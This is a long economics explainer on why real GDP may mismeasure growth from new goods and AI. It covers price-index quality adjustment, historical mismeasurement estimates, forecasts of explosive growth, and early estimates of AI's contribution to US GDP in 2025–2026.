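Each book has a date on which it becomes free. Until then, its price is proportional to the time left, so the price five weeks before that date is about a tenth of the price a year before. People buy a book only when it is less than a year from becoming free, and the quantity they buy is −log(time left in years).

| Time until the book is free | Quantity bought | Spending, relative to the average book on sale | Growth of quantity, yearly rate |
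|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 years | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% |
| 0.1 years | 2.3 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 years | 4.6 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

In every row, spending times growth is 400%, apart from rounding. Spending on a book is proportional to the time left times the quantity, and the quantity's growth rate is one divided by that product, so the two cancel. Real GDP therefore grows at a constant 400% a year. Books that are already free add nothing, because spending on them is zero.

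The 400% figure comes from assuming that a book takes one year to go from its first sale to unlimited supply. If that took 200 years, the same model would give growth of 2% a year. The example shows that growth can stay constant while the supply of one good after another becomes unlimited, but it doesn't show that automation would leave growth unchanged. If machines moved every product through this cycle ten times as fast, real GDP would grow ten times as fast.

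In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell described a less extreme version. A new product's share of spending starts tiny, rises as the product gets cheaper and then shrinks, as it did for cotton cloth in Bessen's data. Growth in real GDP then comes mostly from products in the middle of this cycle, which have a large share of spending and fast-growing output.

Suppose one new product takes 5% of spending for ten years while its output grows by 40% a year, and the output of everything else stays constant. Real GDP then grows by 2% a year. If a new product takes its place every decade, GDP is 7.2 times larger after a century, even though each product's output grew for only ten years.

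Trammell suspects that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since living standards replaced population as the main source of growth. When the interviewer asked how a typical product's share rises and falls, Trammell cited only Bessen's work and suggested more case studies. Without measurements of that rise and fall, nobody can say how much of past growth came from mid-life products.

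### Horii's theory of steady growth

Ryo Horii, an economist at the University of Osaka, has turned a similar idea into a general theory. Standard models explain steady growth by assuming that quantity, quality or variety grows exponentially. This usually requires past discoveries to help new research to an exact degree, and the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find contradicts that assumption. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, shows that measured real GDP can grow at a steady rate without it, under three conditions:

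1. New goods keep arriving, and the same number each year is enough.
2. Each good gets cheaper as it ages, compared with the newest goods and after adjusting for quality.
3. People spend only a limited amount on very old goods.

Long-run growth is then:

*growth = price fall over a product's life, weighted by the quantity bought ÷ total spending on the product over its life*

Suppose every product enters the market at $100, falls steadily in price to $60 over 25 years, and then disappears. A household buys one unit of each product every year. The price of each product falls by $40, and the household spends an average of $80 a year on it for 25 years, or $2,000. Growth is 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2% a year.

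The household in this example always buys 25 things a year for a total of $2,000. Its real consumption rises because each year a product worth $60 leaves the market and a new one worth $100 replaces it. After 35 years, measured real GDP has doubled.

Horii argues that real GDP understates progress more often than it overstates it. Many people would refuse to live 200 years ago at any income, because no amount of money could buy modern medicine then. For them, the progress since then is worth more than any multiple of what people earned at the time.

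In Horii's formula, the number of products launched each year cancels out, so if AI doubled the flow of new products but each one followed the same path of prices and sales, long-run growth would not change. But if the same price fall took 2.5 years instead of 25, growth in the example would be 20%. In both Horii's theory and Trammell's book example, AI would have to make new products cheaper sooner after their launch to raise measured growth. Machines that replicate quickly might well do this, unless each new product is harder to make than the last.

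### Whether this is the Baumol effect again

One reader of the 2025 example objected that it is the Baumol effect under another name. The reader built a version with the same utility function in which both goods exist from the start and nobody automates anything. Productivity grows quickly in good 1 and slowly in good 2. People buy only good 1 until they have enough of it, and then GDP growth gradually falls towards the slower rate. So the slowdown comes from what people want and doesn't require automation or a new invention.

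Trammell accepted that the mechanism is basically the same as in the usual Baumol argument, and the slides by Trammell and Jones label the food and quartets example "Baumol cost disease". But the usual argument relies on tasks that AI leaves to people, so someone who believes in full automation can reply that no such tasks will remain. This reply doesn't work against Trammell's argument, because in it machines make everything and the slow-growing goods are new.

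The slowdown can also be gradual. In the reader's version, if productivity grows by 30% a year in good 1 and 2% in good 2, GDP growth starts at 30% and is still above 10% after 60 years. Growth falls quickly only if the good with slower productivity growth quickly gains a large share of spending, as good 2 does in Trammell's example.

The reader and Trammell still disagreed about whether AI makes a slowdown more likely. The reader thought the past was a reasonable guide, because people have no particular reason to run out of uses for old goods just when AI arrives. Trammell answered that the technology that automates production would also change which goods people can make, so the two events would naturally coincide. At 30% growth, the economy would also soon be hundreds of times larger, far beyond any size at which anyone has observed what people want.

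The reader then asked which product people could not make without full automation, however long they had, and could think only of contrived examples. The reader also expected some people to have wants with no natural limit, such as planet-sized computers or the exploration of other galaxies. Growth would then be fast as long as machines could supply what they wanted.

Past technologies support Trammell on the timing, since electricity made existing goods cheaper and brought new ones, such as refrigerators, in the same decades. But these examples don't show whether new goods would slow growth by more than automation speeds it up. Trammell said in the same exchange that it would be surprising if new goods alone did so, and that they could also raise growth if their output grew faster than average.

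### The case for very fast growth

Trammell takes the case for extreme growth just as seriously. Under the machine-replication formula, growth can approach the rate at which machines can copy themselves. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell treats this as a lower limit on how fast advanced robots could eventually multiply, because evolution has not optimised octopuses for rapid reproduction and because robots could divide the work among specialised factories, while each egg has to build a whole octopus. If a fifth of output went into robots that copied themselves this quickly, the economy would grow about 50,000-fold in a year.

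An octopus population could grow that fast only with unlimited food, and robots would need energy and materials too. The comparison is good evidence that physics permits very fast replication, but much weaker evidence of how fast an economy could grow when it also has to build mines, power plants and chip factories.

The other argument for fast growth is that machines could do what people would have done anyway, but sooner. If they worked 100 times as fast, they could fit a thousand years of discoveries and new products into ten. Trammell sees two gaps in this argument. Some research may have to proceed one step at a time, and the machines might develop different products than people would have.

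If machines automate everything, Trammell's central estimate is that growth would peak at about one million to ten million times today's rate. Trammell gives a 50% chance that the peak would be between ten times and a trillion times today's rate, and a 25% chance that it would be less than ten times. A growth rate counts as the peak only if it lasts long enough for the economy to grow tenfold.

Trammell also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government, and the human touch. Several of these would limit GDP only because people enjoy and pay for them. If governments banned human labour and beach rentals, people would be worse off, but spending would move to things machines can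 make more of, and real GDP would grow explosively.

Combining the two estimates gives the chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate:

*1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2*

Trammell's median forecast is therefore a peak of about ten times today's rate, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. Permanent limits account for two-thirds of the chance of a lower peak. The other third, a one-in-six chance overall, covers every other reason growth might stay below that level after full automation, including new goods, slow adoption and regulation. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell said it would be "pretty weird" if new goods kept growth as low as it is now indefinitely, but thought they might hold it down for a while after the world began to look very different.

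## How price indexes treat better goods and new goods

Real GDP can also be misleading because statisticians have to decide how much of a price difference is inflation and how much reflects a better product. When they mistake better quality for inflation, measured real growth is too low.

Most deflators for American consumer spending come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index (CPI). The bureau tracks the prices of about 83,000 goods and services at 27,000 shops and other sellers, according to *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (Moulton 2018), a review by a former Bureau of Economic Analysis economist.

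### When a phone model changes

Suppose the sample includes a phone that costs $400. As long as the shop sells that model, the collector compares its price with the previous one. If it drops to $380, the index records a fall of 5%. This method, called model matching, works well because the product hasn't changed. In the year to November 2014, collectors found the same item again 73% of the time. The item was temporarily missing 22% of the time, often because it was out of season, and permanently gone 5% of the time.

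Now suppose the phone disappears, and the closest replacement costs $450 and has more memory and a better camera. Matsumoto and Stockburger (2025), in *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes*, describe the bureau's options. With made-up figures for the phone, they give very different results:

| Method | Reasoning | Recorded price change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | The two phones are similar enough to count as the same product | +12.5% |
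| Imputation | Other phones became 1% cheaper, so this one did too | −1% |
| Cost-based adjustment | The better parts cost $40, or $60 with a markup, so the old features would now cost $390 | −2.5% |
| Hedonic adjustment | Buyers pay $80 for the better features, so the old features would now cost $370 | −7.5% |

The $80 in the hedonic adjustment comes from a regression that compares the prices of many phones with their features:

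*price = constant + a × memory + b × camera resolution + …*

The coefficients *a* and *b* estimate how much buyers pay for a little more of each feature. The bureau's page *Quality Adjustment in the CPI* lists clothing, large appliances, televisions, smartphones and rents among the categories that use this method. The method can only account for features that somebody has measured, and a badly chosen equation can do more harm than no adjustment.

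In 2014, collectors treated three-fifths of the replacements as directly comparable. For the rest, the bureau used an explicit adjustment or imputation. Moulton points out that imputation tends to show too little price change, because sellers often wait to change prices until they launch a new model. It understates price declines for electronics, but can also understate price increases for some services.

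Hedonic adjustment has a small effect on inflation, despite its reputation for lowering it. Matsumoto and Stockburger cite an estimate that all quality adjustments together, excluding housing, lower CPI inflation by 0.04 percentage points a year. The adjustments sometimes raise it, because a new model's price goes up by more than its extra features are worth.

### When a new kind of phone appears

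Basic phones stayed on sale for years after smartphones arrived, so price collectors had no reason to replace a basic phone in the sample with a smartphone. Moulton thinks smartphones entered the index mainly through sample rotation, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics renews its whole sample over four years. The index follows changes in the basic phone's price until the month the new sample is linked in, and changes in the smartphone's price after that. According to the bureau, nobody directly compares prices in the old sample with prices in the new one.

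Suppose a smartphone costs $1,000 at its launch and $500 when it enters the sample, while a basic phone costs $100. The index misses the $500 fall before then. Linking then treats the smartphone as equal to five basic phones, because it costs five times as much. A buyer who would have paid $1,200 gains $700 by buying the smartphone at $500, but real GDP does not include this gain.

The error is easier to see when the new product is cheaper. If a taxi to the airport costs $30 and a ride-hailing service makes the same trip for $20, linking treats the cheaper ride as a third worse. When passengers switch, the measured real output of rides falls by a third, even though the same number of people reach the airport. Large discount stores raise the same problem. They charged about 27% less for food than traditional supermarkets, and one study found that counting the savings would lower food inflation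 by 0.32 percentage points a year. Another study, however, attributed much of the price difference to lower quality.

Moulton and two colleagues tested the effect of rotation on televisions. Between 1993 and 1997, a hedonic index that covered every set in the sample fell by 5.7% a year. When they adjusted only for sets that had disappeared from shops, the index fell by 3.6% a year, almost the same as the 3.5% from the bureau's ordinary method. Moulton suspects that the most important improvements were larger and sharper screens, which came in through rotation and so were not adjusted for.

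Rotation would cause larger errors if AI made products change faster. If a new product's price falls 40% every year, it will have fallen 87% after four years, possibly before the product enters the sample. The bureau can add a product to the sample early and adjust for quality, as it decided to do with smartphones, but it would have to do this far more often. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth avoids the problem by assuming that agencies sample prices often enough.

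### Light, dresses and rents

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, avoided linking for one product, light. A traditional index follows the price of candles, then lamp oil, then electricity, and misses the gain each time people switch. Nordhaus instead calculated the price of light itself, as Fouquet and Pearson later did for Britain, and traced it back to Babylonian times. Since the beginning of the nineteenth century, traditional indexes have overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or nearly four percentage points a year.

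Correcting this one price would hardly change total growth. Spending on light peaked at only about 2% of the average British income, so by the share formula even a four-point error changes growth by less than 0.1 points a year. The result matters for GDP only if many other goods also improved without statisticians noticing. Light is also unusually easy to measure because, unlike a dress or a meal, it has a natural unit, the lumen-hour.

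Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026) presents a study of a wide range of goods listed in old Sears catalogues. Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink of MIT used language models to extract product details from 5.1 million listings, then estimated hedonic prices from the text. They find that real consumption of goods in the United States grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold using standard deflators. This raises the estimate of annual growth from 2.6% to about 4.2%, and the gap is widest before the Second World War.

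City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes one example from a study that uses catalogue descriptions. In 1922, $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress. In 1925 it bought a silk and wool one with embroidered sleeves, and in 1928 an even more ornate one in pure silk. An index that followed the price of "a dress" would show no change. However, the descriptions are advertisements, so some of the apparent improvement could be better copywriting. The study also leaves out services.

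Correcting the rent index, by contrast, raises measured inflation. *Rental Prices and the Cost of Living in the United States, 1914–2006* (Lyons, Shertzer and Gray, 2026) finds that housing costs rose 28.4-fold over that period, while the official rent index rose only 10.7-fold. Using the corrected figures raises average inflation from 3.3% to 3.6% a year, which lowers estimates of real growth.

### The Boskin Commission and Moulton's update

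In 1995 the US Senate appointed a commission of five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University, to estimate how much the CPI overstated rises in the cost of living. The government uses the index to raise pensions and adjust tax brackets, so even a small error is expensive. Drawing on earlier research and its own judgement, the commission concluded in December 1996 that the CPI overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

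Moulton repeated the exercise two decades later, and also estimated the error in the price index for consumer spending in GDP:

| Source of error, percentage points a year | CPI, Boskin (1996) | CPI, Moulton (2017) | Consumer spending in GDP, Moulton (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers switch between categories | 0.15 | 0.25 | none |
| Shoppers switch within a category | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| New products and better quality | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
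| Cheaper shops | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Wrong spending weights | not estimated | 0.10 | none |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Chain-weighting removes the first error from GDP. The bureau nearly eliminated the second in 1999 by adopting a formula that accounts for shoppers switching to, for example, whichever ice cream is on sale. New and better products are now by far the largest problem, though Moulton describes these estimates as subjective.

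Moulton estimates that measured output growth for private businesses outside farming was about 1.1 percentage points a year too low in 1996 and 0.65 points too low in 2017. These businesses produce 74% of GDP, so the 2017 error alone lowers measured GDP growth by about half a point, for example from 2.5% to 2%.

These errors are much smaller than the growth rates some people expect from AI. For true growth of 30% to appear as 10%, deflators would have to overstate price rises by about 18% a year. Past errors give no reason to expect an error that large, but products changed much more slowly in the past than they would during explosive growth.

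### Growth missed when products are replaced

Philippe Aghion, Boppart, Klenow and two other economists estimated the error without looking at individual products. When a rival's better product drives an old one off the market, statisticians often impute the price change from products that survived. But nobody has improved on those products, so the imputation misses the gain from the better one.

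Market shares reveal how large the gain was. If newcomers offer better value, customers move to them and the surviving products lose share. The formula is:

*missing growth = yearly percentage loss of share by survivors ÷ (σ − 1)*

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between products. If σ is 4 and survivors lose 1.8% of their share each year, missing growth is 1.8 ÷ (4 − 1), or 0.6 percentage points. A higher σ implies less missing growth, because customers who switch easily will do so even for a slightly better product.

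Moulton reports that Aghion and colleagues' estimate for recent years is 0.6 points, close to Moulton's own 0.65. The agreement is encouraging because the methods are so different, but they do not measure quite the same thing. Aghion and colleagues' market-share method assumes that statisticians correctly measure the improvements surviving producers make to their own goods. If statisticians mismeasure these improvements, as Bils and Klenow's work on durable goods suggests, the total error is larger.

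### The productivity slowdown after 2004

Output per hour in American private business grew by 3.1% a year between 1995 and 2004, but by 1.3% a year between 2004 and 2016. Smartphones and free online services spread in the same years as the slowdown, so some economists suspected that productivity was still growing fast and that the statistics understated its growth. Dynan and Sheiner (2018), in *GDP as a Measure of Economic Well-being*, report that most studies found mismeasurement explained little of the slowdown, though they name Hal Varian and Jan Hatzius among those who gave it a larger role.

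A constant error can't explain a slowdown, because it lowers measured growth equally before and after. The error in annual growth would have had to increase by 1.8 percentage points. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that price indexes for computers and communications equipment had become less accurate, partly because more of the equipment was imported. But firms were also spending a smaller share of their money on this equipment. In Moulton's figures, which draw on their work, the annual error in these prices rose from 7.3 to 8.0 points between 1996 and 2017, while its effect on measured growth in business output fell from 0.26 to 0.18 points.

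Chad Syverson compared the output lost to the productivity slowdown with the value that statistics might have missed. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, business output in 2016 would have been about 24% higher. Syverson put the loss at close to $3 trillion a year, far more than any estimate of the value of free online services. Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh, for example, estimated that value at just over $100 billion, based on the time people spend online. Syverson also found that productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no worse where information technology was more important.

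### Wentworth's transistors

John Wentworth makes a more radical criticism in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although people now own laptops and smartphones that nobody could have bought then at any price. Wentworth blames the use of recent prices to value past output. In one example, people buy three units each of apples and brass, at $1 per unit. Brass then becomes ten times cheaper, and they buy 15 units of brass but still three of apples. Real GDP triples at the old prices but grows by only 36% at the new ones.

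Transistors are the extreme case. Wentworth guesses that their price has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960. The transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices. All the transistors in the world in 1960 would be worth almost nothing at recent prices, so the growth in transistors since then adds little to real GDP when it is measured at those prices. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks goods that technology has not transformed. If so, GDP growth could stay smooth even after a huge jump in AI.

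Readers replied that BEA has not calculated real GDP this way since 1996. It now uses chain-weighting, which values the growth in transistor output in 1975 at 1975 prices. To see how much this matters, suppose transistors always make up 1% of spending, their price falls a trillionfold over 60 years, and the output of everything else stays constant.

| Prices used | Growth of real GDP over 60 years |
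|---|---|
| First year's | 10 billion-fold |
| Last year's | 1% |
| Chained every year | 33% |

Transistor output grows by 58% a year, which adds about half a percentage point to annual growth in chained GDP. If people always divide their budgets in the same proportions, whatever their income, their preferences are homothetic, and real GDP correctly measures how much better off they are. The trillionfold fall in price makes them only a third richer because transistors were always a small part of what they wanted.

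Wentworth mentions chain-weighting and thinks the conclusion still roughly holds over long periods. It does hold for goods whose share of spending shrinks as they get cheaper, but the cause is then the Baumol effect, which depends on what people buy, not on the choice of base year.

The prediction about AI is weaker. In the apples and brass example, the Fisher formula makes real GDP double in one year, because brass took half of spending before the breakthrough. A sudden jump in the output of goods people already spend a lot on would therefore be obvious in the statistics. Wentworth accepts that with chaining, dramatic growth in one sector raises GDP growth for a few years, until its prices have fallen far enough to reduce its weight.

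Chain-weighting doesn't help with entirely new goods, because it requires a price in both years. One reader imagined a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. Real GDP rises a great deal if the pill is very expensive at first and gradually gets cheaper. But if the pill costs almost nothing from the first day, it adds almost nothing to GDP, which could even fall as people stop paying for other medical care.

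### GDP-B: the value of free goods

Free online services have no price to track, and the advertising that pays for them doesn't count as final output. Some economists therefore value the services by what they cost to provide. Moulton reports that this raises measured growth only slightly, because much of the increase in online services replaces newspapers and magazines that advertising used to pay for.

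Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues have proposed a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). They offer people money to give up a service for a while, and they actually pay some of the participants who do. In 2016 and 2017, the typical user wanted about $40–50 to give up Facebook for a month. The researchers calculate that including Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth since 2004.

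This approach measures benefits that GDP leaves out, but the amounts are hard to add up. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Someone who can switch to another messaging app may want very little to give up any one app but a great deal to give up all of them. Adding up separate answers would understate what messaging is worth.

Dynan and Sheiner think changes in real GDP still capture changes in economic well-being reasonably well. Their main reservation is that GDP leaves out unpaid activities, whose importance may be changing. They also accept that current methods may miss much of the benefit from new and improved products.

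### Measuring welfare by the value of a statistical life

Trammell and Jones avoid price indexes. Their measure uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 10,000 workers would give up $1,370 in pay to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million as its VSL.

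People should pay more for safety if they have a better life to lose, and also if they would miss the money less:

*VSL = remaining lifetime utility ÷ utility of one more dollar*

Nobody can observe the utility of a dollar, but saving shows how fast it changes. Suppose savings earn 4.7% interest and people value utility a year from now 1% less than utility today. They will save until a dollar next year is worth about 3.7% less to them than a dollar now. Trammell and Jones combine the two ideas into one formula:

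*growth of lifetime utility = growth of the VSL + rate of time preference − interest rate*

The rate of time preference is the 1% in the example. The formula works with ordinary dollar values, so nobody has to decide how much better a smartphone is than a telegram. It also covers things that GDP leaves out, such as clean air and freedom. The results for the United States are:

| Average growth per year | VSL | Interest rate | Lifetime utility |
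|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Growth of 2.3% a year for 84 years is a sevenfold rise. If Trammell and Jones assume instead that the value of a statistical life grew in line with income, lifetime utility rose fivefold. The standard method, which uses measured consumption and assumes that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, gives only about a twofold rise. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods explain the gap, because they keep giving people something worth buying.

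Lifetime utility rises nearly ninefold by 1980 and then falls by about a fifth, which is hard to believe. The pattern may be due to a change of data, since the figures up to 1980 come from a study of young men's wages and the last one is from the Department of Transportation. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubts that much can be learned from combining the two sources, because different ways of estimating the VSL give such different values.

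The interest rate is an even bigger source of uncertainty. Trammell and Jones use the rate on short-term government debt plus one percentage point, because investors accept a low return on such debt for its convenience. Each additional point lowers the annual growth of lifetime utility by one point, which divides the total rise since 1940 by about 2.3. They calculate that if the right rate is four points above the government's, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. The method therefore can't yet establish whether people are better off, or by how much.

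Trammell lists other reasons why people might pay more for safety. They may fear death more, for instance because fewer of them believe in heaven, or they may see dangerous jobs as riskier than they did before. Savers may also have expected disasters that never came, in which case interest rates don't accurately show how fast the utility of a dollar fell. Trammell finds several of these explanations plausible but doubts that any one of them explains the whole gap.

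## What AI has added to GDP statistics so far

Companies now spend enough on AI to affect US GDP, but so far this spending has added little to growth. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and firms use most AI services to produce other goods and services. AI also improves so quickly that price indexes may miss much of the gain. Weak growth figures could therefore mean that AI has had little effect so far, or that the statistics don't capture its effect.

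### How AI enters the accounts

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. The effect of $100 million of AI spending depends on who buys what:

| Spending of $100 million | Entry in the accounts | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a data centre with American labour and materials | Investment | +$100 million |
| A company buys chips from Taiwan | Investment, minus imports | none |
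| An AI developer trains a new model | Investment in research and software | +$100 million |
| Households subscribe to a chatbot | Consumption | +$100 million |
| Law firms subscribe to an AI service | Intermediate input | none |

AI services that firms buy count toward GDP only through what those firms sell. Suppose a law firm earns $10 million a year from private clients and starts paying $1 million for AI. If its clients pay the same as before, the law firm's added cost offsets the AI company's added revenue, and GDP does not change. If AI helps the firm sell $11 million of legal work, GDP rises by $1 million.

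Economists at Goldman Sachs argued in September 2025 that this treatment leaves out a lot of output. They calculated that AI had raised "true GDP" by $160 billion, or 0.7%, since 2022, while official figures included only $45 billion (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*). But the $115 billion difference includes missing output only if firms got something lasting that should have counted as investment, or if their customers got a better product and the deflator missed the improvement. Otherwise, counting both the AI service and the final product would count the same output twice.

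Free services are a clearer gap in GDP statistics. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures from May 2025, when 15.5 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users, about 4%, paid for a standard subscription. Household consumption, as measured in GDP, includes nothing for the other users.

US GDP statistics don't report AI's share. Even the detailed tables behind them, which list three kinds of powered circular saw blade separately, have no entry for AI alone, as three economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) explain in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026). AI is counted with other chips, software, computer services and research. BEA could build a "satellite account" that measures the AI part of each category, like the accounts it has built for tourism and the digital economy. It would probably have to rely on private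 data, because changing the official surveys would take many years.

### What data centres have added

The most visible effect comes from building and equipping data centres. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that by the third quarter of 2026 this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. He also ran the extra spending through the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, which allows for knock-on spending and higher interest rates. GDP again came out about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. Adding the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, doubles the effect to 0.6%.

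Both figures refer to the level of GDP. The boom began in mid-2024, so even the larger figure amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of annual growth. The import share matters a great deal, because if it were 90%, American producers would get only 0.13% of GDP. Furman thinks the true share could be above 75%. Neither estimate includes any productivity gain from using AI. Furman sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

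Other estimates for 2025 range from nothing to about half a point of growth. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computer equipment. For late 2025, this method puts AI's contribution at 0.75 points before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, Gizmodo reports. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution at 0.4 points, or 0.6 if the BEA had measured the investment fully.

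BEA may be missing some investment. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that GDP would be about 0.4% higher if official data included all the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Any omission would matter most if the trade data already included the imported chips, because the GDP calculation would then subtract equipment that was never added as investment.

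### A price index for AI

Spending figures are a poor measure of how much AI the money buys. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the quality-adjusted output of the American AI sector. They start from projections of the electricity that AI data centres use, and use data on the chips in those centres to work out how many hours each type of chip ran. They then value each hour at the chip's rental price.

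| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| Growth of quality-adjusted AI output | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Very little data exists on how computing is divided between developing models and running them for users, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split and adjust each half separately.

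For the half that serves users, they track prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Each month they find the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance, and they link the months with a Fisher index. The price of a million tokens (fragments of words) falls by about 97% a year, to 1/35 of its earlier level. But answers also get about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer falls to 2.2 ÷ 35, or about 6%, of its earlier level. This 94% annual fall is far faster than the 20–30% considered exceptional for products like semiconductors.

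In 2024, spending on this half grew about 2.45-fold and each dollar bought about 16 times as much, so output grew about 39-fold. In the other half, computing capacity tripled and better algorithms made each unit of computing nearly three times as productive, so the output of new models grew almost ninefold. These are growth rates of 3,798% and 782%, which average 2,290%.

That average uses only the old spending weights. A Fisher index of the same two figures gives about 1,750%. The average also depends on the share of computing assumed to go to developing models. It would be about 1,540% if that share were three-quarters, and about 3,040% if it were one-quarter.

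A more serious doubt is whether benchmark scores measure what buyers value. When the price of summarising a meeting falls by 94%, a company doesn't need 16 times as many summaries. Conversable Economist similarly argues that extra speed and power may be very valuable up to a point and worth much less after that. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge the problem and add that people often use overpowered models for simple tasks. However, many users would probably pay far more for AI than they do now, and the estimates leave out that benefit.

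### What 2,000% growth would do to GDP

To see how much such growth could matter, suppose all AI were a final good that made up 0.3% of GDP in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025, roughly matching the computing spending above. Suppose also that its output grew by 2,000%, or 21-fold, while all other output stayed the same.

- Old weights: 0.3% × 2,000% = 6.0% growth.
- New weights: 1 ÷ (0.007 ÷ 21 + 0.993) = 1.0067, or 0.7% growth.
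- Fisher index: √(1.060 × 1.0067) = 1.033, or 3.3% growth.

Growth rates calculated with old and new prices are very different here, as they were for Wentworth's transistors. When growth is this fast, even the Fisher index depends on the length of each step. If output and spending rise steadily, linking four quarterly steps instead of calculating the whole year at once gives growth of only about 1.5%.

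None of these figures is an estimate of true growth or of the growth that official statistics miss. Firms buy much of this AI as an input, and what it adds to their final products may be far smaller than the improvement in the AI itself. The part that goes into new models is investment, and the output of that investment grew much more slowly than 2,000%. Official GDP already includes some of the growth in AI.

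Korinek and McKelvey give an upper bound of 2 percentage points of extra GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. This bound assumes that every quality improvement in AI passed directly into final output. They do not think mismeasurement is large enough to change the headline figures much today.

They are more worried about the future. Better computer chips helped people work, so the gains depended on what people could do with them. AI might replace workers instead. Buyers would then compare its price with a worker's wages rather than with the price of last year's AI, so prices might stop falling so fast. AI would keep more of its share of spending as its output grew, and growth that barely shows in GDP now could appear there quite suddenly.

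### Growth and productivity in 2026

The U.S. economy grew by about 2.3% over the four quarters through the third quarter of 2026, which is close to its usual pace. Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, but real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An early estimate for that quarter was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software.

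Productivity shows a similar pattern. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the whole year it rose by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak period to about its long-run average. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far. The economists think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that began before generative AI spread. They finished most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

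Imas disagrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, which in March 2026 cited an upward revision of the data as a sign that AI was already raising productivity. The industry data are not clear enough to settle the question. In the main model of a BEA study, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

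GDP statistics may understate AI's effect because of how prices are measured. Carollo and colleagues note that software has become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features, and the price index may count that improvement as inflation.

### Slow adoption or poor measurement

To improve measurement of AI in the economy, Coyle and Poquiz propose that statisticians use transaction records to find out which AI services firms pay for, and ask the main AI companies what customers use those services for. Existing British surveys record whether a firm uses AI but not how much it spends on it, and one of them runs only every three years.

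They also want more detail on how people spend their time at work. A newspaper might use AI to draft routine articles and have its journalists check them. The journalists would keep the same job titles, so employment statistics would not show the change in their work, though surveys of tasks and working time could.

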